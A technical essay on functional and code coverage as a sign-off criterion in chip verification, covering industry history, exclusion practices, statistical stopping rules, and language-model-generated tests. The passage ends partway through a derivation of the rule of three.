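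At tape-out, Intel's team was tracking almost 2.5 million conditions inside individual units of the processor and more than 250,000 involving more than one unit. Its tests had hit almost 90 percent of the first set and 75 percent of the second, so Intel sent the design to manufacture with more than 300,000 listed conditions that no test had hit. Bentley doesn't say how many of these were impossible to reach, or what percentage the criteria required. Combining the two sets of conditions would give about 89 percent, which would hide the weaker result for interactions between units.

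The Pentium 4 team checked a much shorter list of conditions more closely. The chip saved power by stopping the clock in idle parts, and the team identified around 350 conditions under which this should happen. For each one, engineers wrote a checker that recorded whether the condition had occurred and whether the part had powered down when it should. They ran existing tests to see which conditions were already covered, then wrote more tests for the rest. The feature worked fully in the first silicon. That success can't be credited to coverage alone, because the team also ran the same tests with the feature on and off and compared the results cycle by cycle. But a hit on this list was stronger evidence than most coverage hits, because every condition had its own check.

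Coverage data also showed that the tests written to replace the older suite missed most of the microcode paths. The team had not recognized this gap from the number of tests or from how carefully they had been planned.

Around the same time, a start-up went further than Intel and made full coverage a condition of release. Jim O'Connor, who later founded a company that sells coverage software, described it in a forum post, *Spec + RTL + Coverage = Success*. His team had run random tests for a couple of months before finding another bug, and then found no more while the factory was making the chip. Soon after the chip arrived, the engineers found a bug that made one feature unusable. For its next designs, the team required performance measurements and functional coverage of each module and the whole system, and simulated until coverage was complete. O'Connor reports no functional or performance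 problems in those chips, although they did have architectural and layout issues. The comparison is imperfect because the team added coverage only to modules that had changed, so the later chips also contained modules it had already validated.

### From in-house tools to standards

Standards then made it easier for teams to use coverage without building their own tools. In 2005 the IEEE published its first SystemVerilog standard, which included covergroups. These let engineers define functional coverage in the same language as the testbench, in a form that simulators from different vendors could read. In March 2005, EE Times' *Coverage is the heart of verification* described coverage-driven verification as a methodology in which metrics guide the entire flow and help engineers decide when a design is ready for tape-out.

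Accellera released the first full version of the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM) in 2011. It is a library of standard testbench parts, so engineers can reuse a driver or monitor in another project. Mentor, Synopsys and Cadence, the main vendors of verification tools, had each promoted their own libraries. The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) still lists those libraries as separate options in its survey slides, but Foster found in the accompanying report that UVM had become the predominant choice for custom chips.

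UCIS followed in 2012 and gave tools a common format for coverage results. Some of the demand for it came from formal verification. *On Verification Coverage Metrics in Formal Verification and Speeding Verification Closure* reports that as more teams adopted formal tools, they wanted coverage information similar to what they already had from simulation.

### How many teams use it, and how many sign off on it

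Mentor, now part of Siemens, commissioned an industry survey from Far West Research in 2007 and another from Wilson Research Group in 2010. According to Siemens, participants in both surveys did not know who was paying for them. The first three surveys give these adoption rates, taken from Siemens' *Part 9* (2011) and Siemens' *Part 10* (2013):

| Technique | 2007 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
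| Code coverage | 48% | 72% | 70% |
| Functional coverage | 40% | 69% | 66% |
| Assertions in simulation | 37% | 72% | 63% |

(The 2013 post prints "2010" beside the 66 percent for functional coverage, but the context makes clear that it belongs to 2012.)

Use of constrained-random simulation rose from 41 to 69 percent between 2007 and 2010, almost exactly in step with functional coverage. Siemens attributes part of the growth in functional coverage to constrained-random simulation, because teams can't use random tests effectively without coverage. The problem that Digital described in 1996 had become common. The exact size of the increase is less certain, because a different company ran the second survey. The small declines in 2012 could also come from a different mix of respondents. A team counts as a user whether it covers the whole chip or one block.

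Using functional coverage is also much easier than making tape-out depend on it. O'Connor, who watched a presentation of the 2012 results, reports that only 25 percent of teams used functional coverage as a sign-off criterion. If this figure and the 66 percent that measured functional coverage come from the same group of projects, fewer than four in ten of the teams that measured it used it to decide when to stop. The 25 percent figure is second-hand, and O'Connor had a commercial reason to find it disappointing. Siemens gives no percentage but reports that, over the previous five years, coverage had become more important for sign-off and other criteria had become less important.

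Later reports describe further growth. In Semiconductor Engineering's *When Is Verification Complete?*, Harry Foster, Mentor's chief verification scientist, who writes the survey reports, says that more and more teams "have to close coverage in order to achieve sign off". His 2020 report, based on 1,492 participants, charts the use of simulation techniques, but the text says only that the industry continues to mature. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that adoption of coverage-driven verification grew over most of the past 20 years. These sources are evidence of a long rise in use, but they can't show what share of teams now treats coverage as a condition for tape-out. In 2024, Siemens also changed how it recruits participants, which makes comparisons with the early surveys harder.

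The figures in the table leave out FPGAs, at least for 2012. Engineers can reconfigure these chips after manufacture, so fixing a mistake doesn't require new masks. In the 2012 survey, 31 percent of participants working on FPGAs were on projects that did no RTL simulation. Siemens describes the traditional approach to FPGAs as "burn and churn", which means loading the design into a chip and debugging it in the lab. Teams that can correct a chip cheaply have less need to decide in advance when they have tested enough.

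### Why a percentage appealed

Managers like coverage because it measures progress against a total. A report that tests have hit 28,000 of 32,000 bins appears to show how much work remains, which a report of 40,000 passing tests does not. An article on the industry site Design & Reuse recommends charting coverage for each feature of the design and explaining why any feature has fallen behind. The chart lets managers find the cause of a delay and gives designers and verification engineers a shared goal they can reach.

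The same article calls coverage an objective measure and claims that nobody can manipulate the numbers, because a tool produces them. This is true only of the counting, since engineers still choose the bins and their weights.

Pursuing a complete score can also distract people from what it measures. Sean Safarpour of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering about customers who push hard to prove 100 percent of their properties. He said engineers spend a lot of time on the last five, then discover there is no specification. Without one, nobody can tell whether the properties describe what the chip is supposed to do, even if they are all true.

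Customers want evidence that they can inspect. Malka and colleagues call coverage analysis the main technique for "checking and showing" that testing has been thorough. They expected that software developers would soon have to demonstrate adequate testing, and warned of lawsuits over software errors that harmed users. In chips, the pressure to provide such evidence is greatest in fields such as cars and medical devices. Foster reported in 2020 that 42 percent of custom-chip projects worked under a safety standard. Pete Hardee of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that such projects need traceability, a record that connects each requirement to the evidence for it. He defined sign-off as the point at which "no checkers are failing while reaching a defined level of coverage". This definition requires correct results as well as coverage, but the team chooses the level of coverage, which Hardee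 said depends on the application.

Suppliers of design blocks have a similar reason to measure coverage. Many chips contain blocks that another company designed, such as a processor core or the connections between parts of the chip. The buyer can't easily repeat the supplier's testing, so a coverage report gives the two companies something specific to discuss. Foster considers code and functional coverage well suited to these blocks but less effective for whole systems.

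But a supplier may sell the same block in thousands of configurations. Sonics, which designed on-chip connections, generated roughly 1,000 random systems a night and tested each fairly lightly. It also gave customers the same testing technology so they could check the configuration they had bought. David Parry of Oski Technology, which specialised in formal verification, pointed out that such a supplier must cover the logic of each configuration it tests and also test enough of the possible configurations.

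## How does a team reach 100 percent, and 100 percent of what?

A team can raise its coverage score by covering more items on its list or by removing items from it, and most projects do both. Mentor Graphics' *Expediting the Code Coverage Closure Using Static Formal Techniques* (2015) cites a customer that spent 180 person-weeks on one design writing missing tests and another 270 deciding which uncovered items to remove. Mentor sold a tool for the second task, so it may have picked an extreme case.

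### The closure loop

Teams close coverage by repeating the same steps, often for months:

1. Run the whole test suite, which engineers call a regression. Teams usually do this overnight with new random seeds. The rules of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, appear in Open Se Cura's *Signoff Checklist* and recommend starting with 100 seeds for each random test.
2. Merge the coverage from the runs that passed.
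3. Sort the holes by likely cause. One operating mode that no test has switched on can leave thousands of conditions and tens of thousands of register bits uncovered, according to Mohan (2026), in *Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis*.
4. Decide what to do about each hole or group of holes.
5. Run the regression again, and continue until coverage reaches the threshold.

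The fourth step takes the most skill. The easiest remedy is often to change the constraints on the random generator. The generator in the first section almost never filled its queue because it read twice as often as it wrote. Swapping the two proportions would keep the queue full about half the time but hardly ever empty, so the team would run both settings and merge the results.

If no general setting reaches a coverage hole, an engineer can write a directed test for it. Sometimes a design bug causes the hole, for example by holding a signal at 0, and a designer has to fix the bug.

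Other holes may be impossible to reach. The team can check these with a formal tool, which may prove that no input reaches the item, find an input sequence that does, or end without an answer. At the memory maker Micron, a formal tool examined 2,258 items. It proved 347 unreachable, which the team's own analysis had missed. It found 1,860 reachable and gave no answer for the other 51.

A definite answer from a formal tool may still need more work. Engineers at Rockwell Automation used one to try to prove that a combination of conditions, which their tests had never hit, could not occur. The tool found a sequence that produced the combination, but the sequence broke the rules of the protocol. To settle the matter, an engineer would have to add those rules as assumptions and run the tool again.

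The last option is to exclude the item on human judgement, perhaps because it belongs to a feature that the product will never use.

### Why the last few percent take so long

Coverage tends to rise quickly at first and then more slowly. Mohan estimates that constrained-random testing soon reaches 80 to 85 percent, and that the rest takes weeks or months of manual work. Simple probability explains much of this slowdown.

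Suppose a list has n bins, and each random test hits exactly one of them, with every bin equally likely. When k bins are still empty, the next test has a k/n chance of hitting a new one, so the team can expect to wait n/k tests for it. Adding up the waits from the first bin to the last gives the expected total:

n/n + n/(n − 1) + … + n/2 + n/1 = n × H_n, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For 1,000 bins, H_n is about 7.485, so the team should expect to run about 7,485 tests. The first 900 bins take about 2,300 of them, and the last 100 take nearly 5,200. The final bin takes 1,000 tests on average, more than the first 500 bins combined (about 690).

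A real test usually hits many bins at once, which makes the job shorter. But real bins also differ greatly in how likely they are, and the rarest ones can dominate the total. If a test has probability p of hitting a bin, the chance that N independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^N. To get that chance down to d, a team needs about

N = ln(1/d) / p

tests. For a bin that one test in a million hits, 95 percent confidence (d = 0.05) takes about 3 million tests. If each test ran for a minute, that would be almost six years on one computer, or about two days on a thousand. Crosses produce many bins like this, because two independent events that each happen in one test in a thousand will coincide in only one in a million.

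The formula shows how adjusting the generator can reduce the number of tests needed. If a new constraint raises p from one in a million to one in a thousand, 3,000 tests are enough. However, random testing can't prove an item unreachable, since p could be very small without being zero.

### How the score can rise without new tests

Suppose a team's tests have hit 870 of 1,000 bins. Each row of this table changes the list and leaves the tests alone:

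| Change to the list | Bins hit | Bins counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 1,000 | 87.0% |
| Exclude 100 empty bins | 870 | 900 | 96.7% |
| Drop a cross with 200 bins, of which 90 are hit | 780 | 800 | 97.5% |
| Merge each empty bin with a neighbour that has a hit | 870 | 870 | 100% |

The team could also lower its threshold from 95 to 85 percent and declare closure at the original score.

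Any of these changes may be right. The 100 bins may be impossible to hit, the cross may combine unrelated settings, and the design may treat neighbouring bins identically. But someone who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether the changes improved the list or just made it easier to complete.

Exclusions can raise coverage substantially. In an example from Mentor Graphics, tests had hit 93 of the 98 statements in one file of a bus controller. The tool excluded the other five, and statement coverage became 93 out of 93, or 100 percent. In another of the company's examples, exclusions raised functional coverage from 28.1 to 48.2 percent. Engineers at Microsoft, who needed 100 percent for sign-off, saw their code coverage rise from 87 to 97 percent.

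NVIDIA had a similar experience on three related chips, with more than 100 million coverage items to hit. Reddy (2024), in *Reducing Manual Effort and Achieving Better Chip Verification Coverage*, reports that excluding unreachable items raised coverage by 10 to 20 percent, more than any other technique the team tried. The article comes from Synopsys, which sells the tool. Excluding the items did not improve the tests, but if the proofs are sound, the higher scores are more accurate, because the old totals included items that no test could hit.

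Thresholds also differ, even within one project. OpenTitan requires 90 percent code coverage and 70 percent functional coverage at the second of its three verification stages, and 100 percent of both at the third. V2S, a later addition to the second stage, adds security tests but keeps the lower thresholds.

lowRISC, which develops OpenTitan, issued release notes at a milestone before the production tape-out. They state that blocks without major changes since an earlier tape-out, for engineering samples, had been signed off at V2S. This suggests that those blocks went into the earlier silicon without meeting the 100 percent rule. OpenTitan's *OTBN Checklist*, which covers the chip's cryptographic coprocessor, marks the V2S coverage review as done and the 100 percent code coverage item as "Not Started". Verification was due to continue after the milestone, so the lower stage was not necessarily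 the end of the work.

*Signoff Criteria for Verification by Thinking Ahead* (Chattar, 2020) gives the chip designer Arm's target for line and branch coverage as "95% cover, 100% explained". For functional coverage, tests must hit every item in the most important tier. In the second tier, coverage in the high 90s is enough if the team can explain every hole. The same tests could score 95 percent under this rule and 100 percent after exclusions, but Arm's figure has the advantage of still showing the holes.

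### What a sound exclusion review requires

Reviewers should first establish why the item is unreachable, because the reason may be a bug. In one of Mentor's examples, a block of logic sets a two-bit signal only to 00, 01 or 11, and another block has a branch for the value 10. No test can reach that branch, so a tool will offer to exclude it. But whoever wrote the second block seems to have expected a 10. If the specification calls for one, the first block is wrong and the exclusion would hide the bug. Mentor warns that dead code often comes from such mistaken assumptions, which can lead to critical bugs.

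Next, the reviewers need evidence that fits the claim. If the claim is that no test can reach something, they need a proof and the assumptions behind it. Engineers at Microsoft checked one surprising set of exclusions by extracting the code and running all 64k possible cases, which convinced them that the tool was right. For a claim that something doesn't need testing, the reviewers need a reason that someone can trace to the specification or to how the product will be used.

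The evidence also has to apply to the specific copy of the block. NVIDIA's chips contained many copies of the same blocks, and the inputs fixed to constants differed between copies. Code that was dead in one copy could be live in another, so each copy needed its own exclusions.

Someone other than the person responsible for the score should approve the list of exclusions. OpenTitan's rules call for a review that includes the block's designers, one or two other verification engineers, the chip's design and verification leads and a security architect, as applicable. The reviewers are expected to check the exclusions closely for gaps in the testing. At Microsemi, a formal tool generated a list in three hours, a job the company estimated would take people about three weeks, and the design team still reviewed the list for sign-off.

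Exclusions also go out of date, which Mentor calls "waiver rot". Verification Academy's *Maintaining code coverage waivers* notes that exclusions entered through a tool's graphical interface are usually tied to a file and line number. If a designer inserts lines above the excluded code, the exclusion may then apply to different code. Exclusions written into the source code are less sensitive to such changes.

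New kinds of tests can invalidate an exclusion even when the code stays the same. OpenTitan has circuits that detect tampering, and a formal tool may mark some of them unreachable because no normal input triggers them, but tests that deliberately inject faults can. The project's rules therefore require engineers to generate and review these exclusions again once the fault tests exist. Engineers must also add back to the coverage measurement any whole security blocks they excluded to reach the second stage's thresholds.

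### From tuning generators to writing tests

Engineers have been trying to automate the loop for more than 20 years. In 2003, Shai Fine and Avi Ziv of IBM used a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to link a generator's settings to the coverage they produced. An engineer could then use the model in reverse to find settings likely to hit a given coverage hole.

Later tools used machine learning to choose which tests to run. Chattar describes one at Arm that learned how likely each type of test was to hit each functional bin, then changed how many runs each type received. It reached 77.73 percent average functional coverage with 2,650 tests, where 5,976 tests had previously reached 77.68 percent. Reddy reports that NVIDIA used a Synopsys machine-learning tool to get 33 percent more functional coverage from the same number of runs. In another experiment, NVIDIA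 added reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and the combination found four unique bugs.

These methods adjust a testbench that people have built, whereas a language model can write new tests itself. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports on a 2026 industry survey in which 82.8 percent of 604 participants used AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0 percent had integrated it broadly across their verification work. Coverage analysis was a leading use, and lack of trust was a main barrier. The survey counted older machine learning as AI, so the 82.8 percent figure doesn't show how many teams use language models.

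Most language-model systems automate the loop directly. The model writes a test, a simulator runs it, and the coverage report goes back to the model with the holes marked. *Spec2Cov* (Lowe, Hilaneh and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-4o for 26 designs of 14 to 4,492 lines. It first gave the model only the specification and a list of the design's inputs and outputs, because a model given the RTL may copy the designer's mistakes into its tests. It then showed the model the RTL and gave it up to 20 rounds to fill the holes.

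The tests reached 100 percent line coverage on 16 of the 26 designs. They reached 56 and 49 percent on the two largest, even after Lowe and colleagues merged several independent attempts. A 21-line cipher stayed at 80 percent, so size wasn't the only obstacle. The largest design was less than half a percent as long as the Pentium 4's RTL. Lowe and colleagues measured only whether the tests ran and which lines they executed, so their results don't show how many bugs such tests would catch.

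Abdelatty and colleagues went further in *CovR* and trained models to produce coverage. After an initial round of training on the 16,514 examples described earlier, a model wrote eight testbenches for each design. A simulator ran them, and the model received a reward for each one:

reward = 0.02 (correct format) + 0.13 (compiles and runs) + 0.85 × average code coverage.

A testbench in the wrong format received no reward, and one that didn't run received only the 0.02. With this training, a small model's average coverage from a single attempt rose from 67 to 88 percent on a set of 203 tasks, and from 42 to 73 percent on a harder set of 83. These were also small benchmark designs. The reward had no term for checking the design's outputs, because the testbenches supplied only inputs and left that to other software.

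Vedantam applied a language model to functional coverage. In each round, the agent picks one empty bin and gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 the RTL, the bin's name and any errors from the previous attempt. The model writes a test, and the agent runs it and merges the coverage. The agent stops when coverage reaches 98 percent and a separate test finds no data errors, or after eight rounds.

The three designs were a queue with two clocks, a serial transmitter and a bridge between two buses:

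| Design | Bins | Before the agent | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-clock queue | 36 | 33 hit (91.7%) | 100% |
| Serial transmitter | 18 | 16 hit (88.9%) | 100% |
| Bus bridge | 46 | 31 hit (67.4%) | 100% |

All 12 logged runs that Vedantam counts ended at 100 percent, and ten needed four rounds or fewer. The sample is small, since the agent had only 20 empty bins to hit across the three designs. Vedantam did not test whether more random seeds would also have hit them. The count also excludes an unknown number of runs that made no progress because the agent started with notes from an earlier session.

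The requirement for no data errors is weaker than it looks, because the separate test uses fixed inputs and so checks the design but not the tests that the model wrote. Vedantam examined one generated test by hand, and it passed all 463 checks. No independent monitor checked the other generated tests.

### Dirty coverage

A generated test can hit a bin by breaking the rules of the design. Mohan calls the result "dirty coverage". For example, a test might force a controller into its error state with a combination of settings that the specification forbids. The simulator still counts the hit and the hole disappears from the report, so nobody writes a legal test for that state.

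People produce dirty coverage too, as Vedantam did when his testbench read from the queue on the wrong clock. But language models make the problem more pressing because they can write many tests that nobody reads. Vedantam cites a benchmark by Kochar and colleagues in which the input sequences that leading models wrote from specifications passed a trusted reference design only 15.7 to 21.7 percent of the time. The benchmark's task was harder than Vedantam's because his agent also sees the RTL and gets simulator feedback.

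Mohan's system, ARGUS, is designed to keep dirty coverage out. It extracts the legal modes, value ranges and signal rules from the specification and the RTL, and uses them to constrain the tests. Without this step, 8 of 31 generated tests for one part of an AI chip failed their output checks because they broke a rule about how the block combines data. ARGUS also merges a new test's coverage only if the test compiles, runs once without errors, and hits the hole it was written for. Mohan reports no dirty merges. However, the run can catch an illegal input only if a checker or reference model flags it.

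### When the machine can also shorten the list

ARGUS writes exclusions as well as tests. If a module has more than ten holes, it groups them by likely cause and looks for one test that will hit the whole group. If there are ten or fewer, it examines each hole and either writes a test or tries to prove the item unreachable. It can therefore raise both numbers in the table below, which starts from a single basic test of each design:

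| Design | Items | First test | After new tests | Items excluded | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan serial port (UART) | 1,982 | 33.5% | 96.5% | 70 | 100% |
| OpenTitan I2C bus controller | 3,906 | 27.7% | 93.7% | 246 | 100% |
| OpenTitan AES encryption core | 19,147 | 62.7% | 78.5% | 4,120 | 100% |
| Data-layout unit of an AI chip | 7,970 | 47.2% | 65.4% | 2,756 | 100% |

Tests produced most of the increase in the score on the first two designs, but exclusions added more than tests on the other two. A fifth design, also from an AI chip, had 343,122 items, and ARGUS excluded all 13,879 remaining holes.

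The reasons for the exclusions matter more than the final scores. In the encryption core, 4,016 of the 4,120 excluded items belong to masking, a defence that mixes random values into the calculation so that attackers can't work out the key from the chip's power use. This build had masking switched off, so no test could have reached those items. The 100 percent result therefore applies only to the core without masking, and a product that relied on masking would need its own tests.

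Some of the other exclusions deserve a second look. Another 93 in the same core involve duplicated logic that guards against faults, and OpenTitan's rules call for engineers to review such code again after fault injection. In the serial port, ARGUS excluded the upper 12 bits of a 24-bit timeout counter. A long enough wait will normally set a counter's upper bits, so a reviewer should check whether these are unreachable or only take a long time to set. Mohan reports auditing all 21,071 exclusions and finding no mistakes, but Mohan also created the system and is the paper's only author.

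### What happens to the number when a machine optimises it

Coverage is more informative when it is a by-product of broad testing. In the earlier example, a random suite that had hit all 1,000 bins would have hit each one about seven times on average, with the rest of the design in a different state each time. A suite generated only for coverage could hit each bin just once, by the shortest route. Both suites would score 100 percent, but the one generated for coverage, like IBM's selection of 742 tests out of 500,000, would lack the repeated hits that can expose unlisted bugs.

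In the CovR experiments, a large rise in coverage produced very little improvement on one test of finding bugs. Abdelatty and colleagues used their trained model to supply inputs for two existing verification systems, and average coverage rose by 19 percentage points. They also planted ten errors in each design, and the share of testbenches that caught all ten rose by only 1.2 points. This measure is strict, since a testbench that went from catching five errors to catching nine would get no credit. The systems' checkers may also have limited the gain, because better inputs don't help if the checkers miss the wrong output.

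With the extra inputs, the share of testbenches that passed a correct design also fell by 4.5 percentage points. Abdelatty and colleagues attribute the drop to mistakes in the reference models, also written by language models, that the extra inputs exposed and the old ones had missed.

Human engineers also write tests just to fill bins, but an engineer who spends a day on an empty bin has to find out why it is empty, and sometimes finds a bug along the way. An agent can fill the bin in a few minutes, before anyone has asked why it was empty. But automation can also help find the cause of a hole. On one AI chip, ARGUS traced a persistent hole to a program that had generated unnecessary write logic for nine read-only units.

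Vedantam's next step is to attach the independent monitor to every test the model writes and report how often the monitor rejects a test that closed coverage. A team could use that rate to estimate how much of the coverage score from model-written tests to trust.

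## Which other signals tell a team to stop?

A team can raise its coverage score without learning anything new about the chip, so it usually checks the score against other evidence before tape-out. SemiWiki lists several common measures, including the rate of new bugs and the number of cycles since the last bug and since the last RTL change. Intel combined coverage with similar counts on the Pentium 4. Engineers often judge these numbers by eye, but statisticians have also tried to derive stopping rules from them.

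### Bug-discovery curves

Many teams chart the number of bugs they find each week. Managers expect the number to rise while the team gets up to speed and then fall as fewer bugs remain, and some companies make a low enough rate a condition for tape-out. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Bug Escapes And The Definition Of Done*, an engineer who first saw such a chart at National Semiconductor objects that the rate may have fallen because "the verification team simply got tired" and the remaining bugs were hard to find.

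The rate can also fall because the tests have already found most of the bugs they can find. Suppose a design has 130 bugs, the current tests can reach 100 of them, and each week the team finds a fifth of the reachable bugs that remain. It finds 20 bugs in the first week, 16 in the second and 13 in the third. After 20 weeks it is finding only about one a month, but 31 bugs remain, and these tests will never find 30 of them.

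In *Design Reliability* (1998), Malka and Ziv of IBM tried to use statistics to extract more information from such curves. They used eight and a half months of random-simulation records from two PowerPC designs. The simulations found 719 bugs in 68 billion cycles on Processor A, a complete processor, and 236 bugs in 2.4 billion cycles on Processor B, the execution units of another processor.

They began with the Laplace test, which checks whether a fall in the bug rate is more than chance. If bugs arrive at a constant rate over a period T, their average discovery time should be close to T/2. For n bugs, the test calculates

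u = (average discovery time − T/2) / (T / √(12n)).

If a team finds 48 bugs in 100 days, and the average discovery date is day 40, u is −10 / 4.17, or −2.4. Malka and Ziv treat values between −2 and 2 as no clear trend, so this would count as a real fall in the rate of bug discovery. Teams can also measure time in simulated cycles, so that a week when the computers sat idle doesn't look like an improvement.

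On Processor B, the bug rate rose between 200 and 500 million cycles. Malka and Ziv traced the rise to a major function that the team had just started testing. Until then, the bug-rate curve could not have contained any information about that function, however good the curve looked.

They then fitted three models from software engineering to Processor A's curve and projected them to 120 billion cycles. Although fitted to the same data, the models predicted totals from 756 to 886 bugs, leaving between 37 and 167 still to find. Their forecasts of the average time between failures ranged from 355 million to 4.3 billion cycles.

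Malka and Ziv chose the best-fitting model and checked it three months later. It had predicted about 71 new bugs for that period, and the team had found 75. The forecast was impressive, but it was for only one processor and covered only bugs that the same kind of testing would find. The best model for Processor A also gives no final total, because it predicts that bugs will keep appearing at an ever slower rate. Someone still has to decide what rate is low enough to stop.

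The difficulty of the latest bugs can help explain why a team is finding fewer of them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Measuring The Complexity Of Processor Bugs To Improve Testbench Quality* recommends giving every bug a complexity score from the start of verification. The engineer behind the method considers a testbench strong if it can find bugs that score 8 or 9, and puts the limit of today's best simulation testbenches at 10. If a team stops finding bugs after finding only simple ones, its tests may be too weak to find harder ones.

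### Statistical rules for coverage

Coverage growth also slows as testing continues, and it is easier to model than bug discovery because the team knows how many items are left to cover. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives a simple rule for fuzzing, which tests software automatically with huge numbers of generated inputs. A tester could stop when the inputs reach fewer than, say, 10 new branches in 15 minutes.

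More elaborate rules estimate what further testing would gain. In a 2001 DATE conference paper, *High Quality Behavioral Verification Using Statistical Stopping Criteria*, Hajjar, Chen and colleagues compared a new rule of this kind with seven existing ones. They used 14 VHDL designs with 207 to 591 branches each. Every design went through one phase of functional tests and then four phases of random tests, and the rule determined when to move from one phase to the next.

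One of the older rules, by Howden, is short enough to apply by hand. The team picks a rate B and a confidence level C. Once the share of tests that reach a new branch has dropped below B, it runs N more tests, where

C = 1 − (1 − B)^N.

A team can run N tests and stop if none of them reaches a new branch. Otherwise it carries on and tries again later. To be 95 percent confident that a test's chance of reaching a new branch is below 1 percent, the team needs an N of 299. This calculation assumes that each test has the same independent chance of reaching a new branch. Hajjar and colleagues object that branches come in clumps, because a test that gets past one decision for the first time often reaches several branches behind it.

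Their own rule is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from an assumption and revises it as results come in. It forecasts two quantities and multiplies them. One is the chance that test number t reaches anything new:

p(t) = 1.44 × ln(t / (t − 1)).

For large t this is about 1.44/t, so after 1,000 tests it is 0.14 percent. Hajjar and colleagues chose the shape of this curve in advance from experiments, which is why they call the rule "static". The other quantity is the number of new branches to expect if the test does reach something:

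size = 1 + g × (1 + x − n) / (1 + G).

Here x is the number of branches covered so far and n is the number of tests that covered something new. The factor g shrinks over time, and G is the sum of its values at those n tests. If g is held at 1 for simplicity, G equals n. If 49 of the first 1,000 tests covered something new, for a total of 150 branches, the expected size is 1 + 102/50, or about 3. The next test should therefore cover 3 × 0.00144 new branches, or about one for every 230 tests. The team stops when the expected gain is worth less than the cost of the tests.

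To compare the rules, Hajjar and colleagues gave each one a figure of merit:

figure of merit = coverage − α × clock cycles used.

The constant α weighs testing time against coverage. Three values were tried, making one percentage point of coverage worth 1,000, 200 or 100 clock cycles. The table shows average results for some of the rules, scaled so that the Bayesian rule's result is 1.

| Rule | 1,000 cycles per point | 200 cycles per point | 100 cycles per point |
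|---|---|---|---|
| Static Bayesian | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Howden's formula | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Howden's formula, allowing for dependence between discoveries | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| No early stop | 0.10 | −4.5 | −11.4 |

The Bayesian rule did best when testing was expensive, but Howden's much simpler formula did nearly as well. Across all 14 designs combined, the Bayesian rule reached 89 percent of the branches that the full runs reached, using less than 2 percent of the cycles. Two of the designs gave identical results under every rule, so the evidence is weaker than the number of designs suggests.

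The Bayesian rule also failed badly on a design called 8251, which the totals don't show. It stopped after 2,275 cycles with 74 of 207 branches covered. The full run covered 161 but took 81,500 cycles, and it scored worse because the score penalizes cycles. The full run would have scored better if a percentage point of coverage had been worth more than about 1,900 cycles. The Pentium 4 team simulated more than 5 billion cycles a week, so a chip team might well accept that trade. α can't be derived mathematically, and on this design it determined which result scored better.

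### The chance that the next test finds something new

The Bayesian rule assumes a curve for how quickly the rate of discoveries falls. Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented an estimate that doesn't need one. They were breaking German naval codes at the time, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

Suppose a team has run n random tests, each of which hits one bin, and wants to know the chance that the next test will hit a new one. Take any of the n tests and imagine that it had run last. It would have been a discovery only if no other test had hit its bin, so that the bin was hit exactly once overall. If f₁ bins have been hit exactly once, then f₁ of the n tests would have been discoveries. The next test comes from the same generator, so its chance of a discovery is about

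f₁ / n.

The same result follows from algebra. If a test hits bin i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of bins hit exactly once in n tests is the sum of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) over all bins. Dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the chance that the nth test hits a bin that the first n − 1 missed.

For example, if 20 bins have been hit exactly once in 50,000 tests, the estimated chance that the next test hits a new bin is 20/50,000, or 0.0004. The team can expect to run about 2,500 more tests to reach the next new bin.

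Because a chip test usually hits many bins, f₁/n estimates the expected number of new bins per test, which can be much higher than the chance of finding anything new. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth test enters a large unexplored region. The number of items hit once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the tests that hit at least one such item and divide by n. If the 20 bins above all came from 5 tests, the estimated chance would be 5/50,000, or 0.0001. On eight real programs, a tester using the older estimate to wait for a given level of risk would have wasted about seven times as much time before stopping.

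*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the original estimate into fuzzing by treating program paths as an ecologist treats species. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had come up only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million, or one new path every 15 minutes.

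The time since the last discovery was much less reliable. It was 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours, even though discoveries had become about ten times rarer. This counts against using the number of cycles since the last bug as a sign-off measure, since that also depends on a single gap.

Böhme also used the numbers of paths seen once and twice to estimate how many paths AFL would ever find. These estimates were less stable. They implied that AFL had found 78 percent of its paths at 12 hours and 98 percent at 24 hours. The 24-hour estimate put the total at roughly 5,200 paths, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. Measured against the final estimate of 5,408, the figures were closer to 91 percent at 12 hours and 94 percent at 24 hours.

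All these estimates assume that the tests come from a fixed distribution. AFL breaks this assumption by design, because it concentrates on variations of inputs that have reached something new. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme's method forecast 71.7 percent statement coverage at 15 minutes, but actual coverage was 83.3 percent because AFL had adapted and reached a new part of the program. A tester who relied on the forecast might have stopped just before the jump. Most of his later forecasts were within one percentage point of the actual coverage.

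Chip teams also adapt their tests whenever they target coverage holes, so a count over the whole project mixes tests from many generators. A team could freeze the generator near the end and count only the tests it runs after that, but the estimate would then apply only to that generator. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes two checks on estimates of total reachable coverage. One uses artificial programs whose reachable parts are known, and the other groups the same data into longer or shorter intervals to see whether the estimate changes.

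### What a run without failures can prove

The limit of 3/n on the Pentium 4's failure rate, in the first section, came from the rule of three. The rule needs only the number of tests, n, and the fact that none failed. It looks for the failure rate p at which such a clean run would be only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

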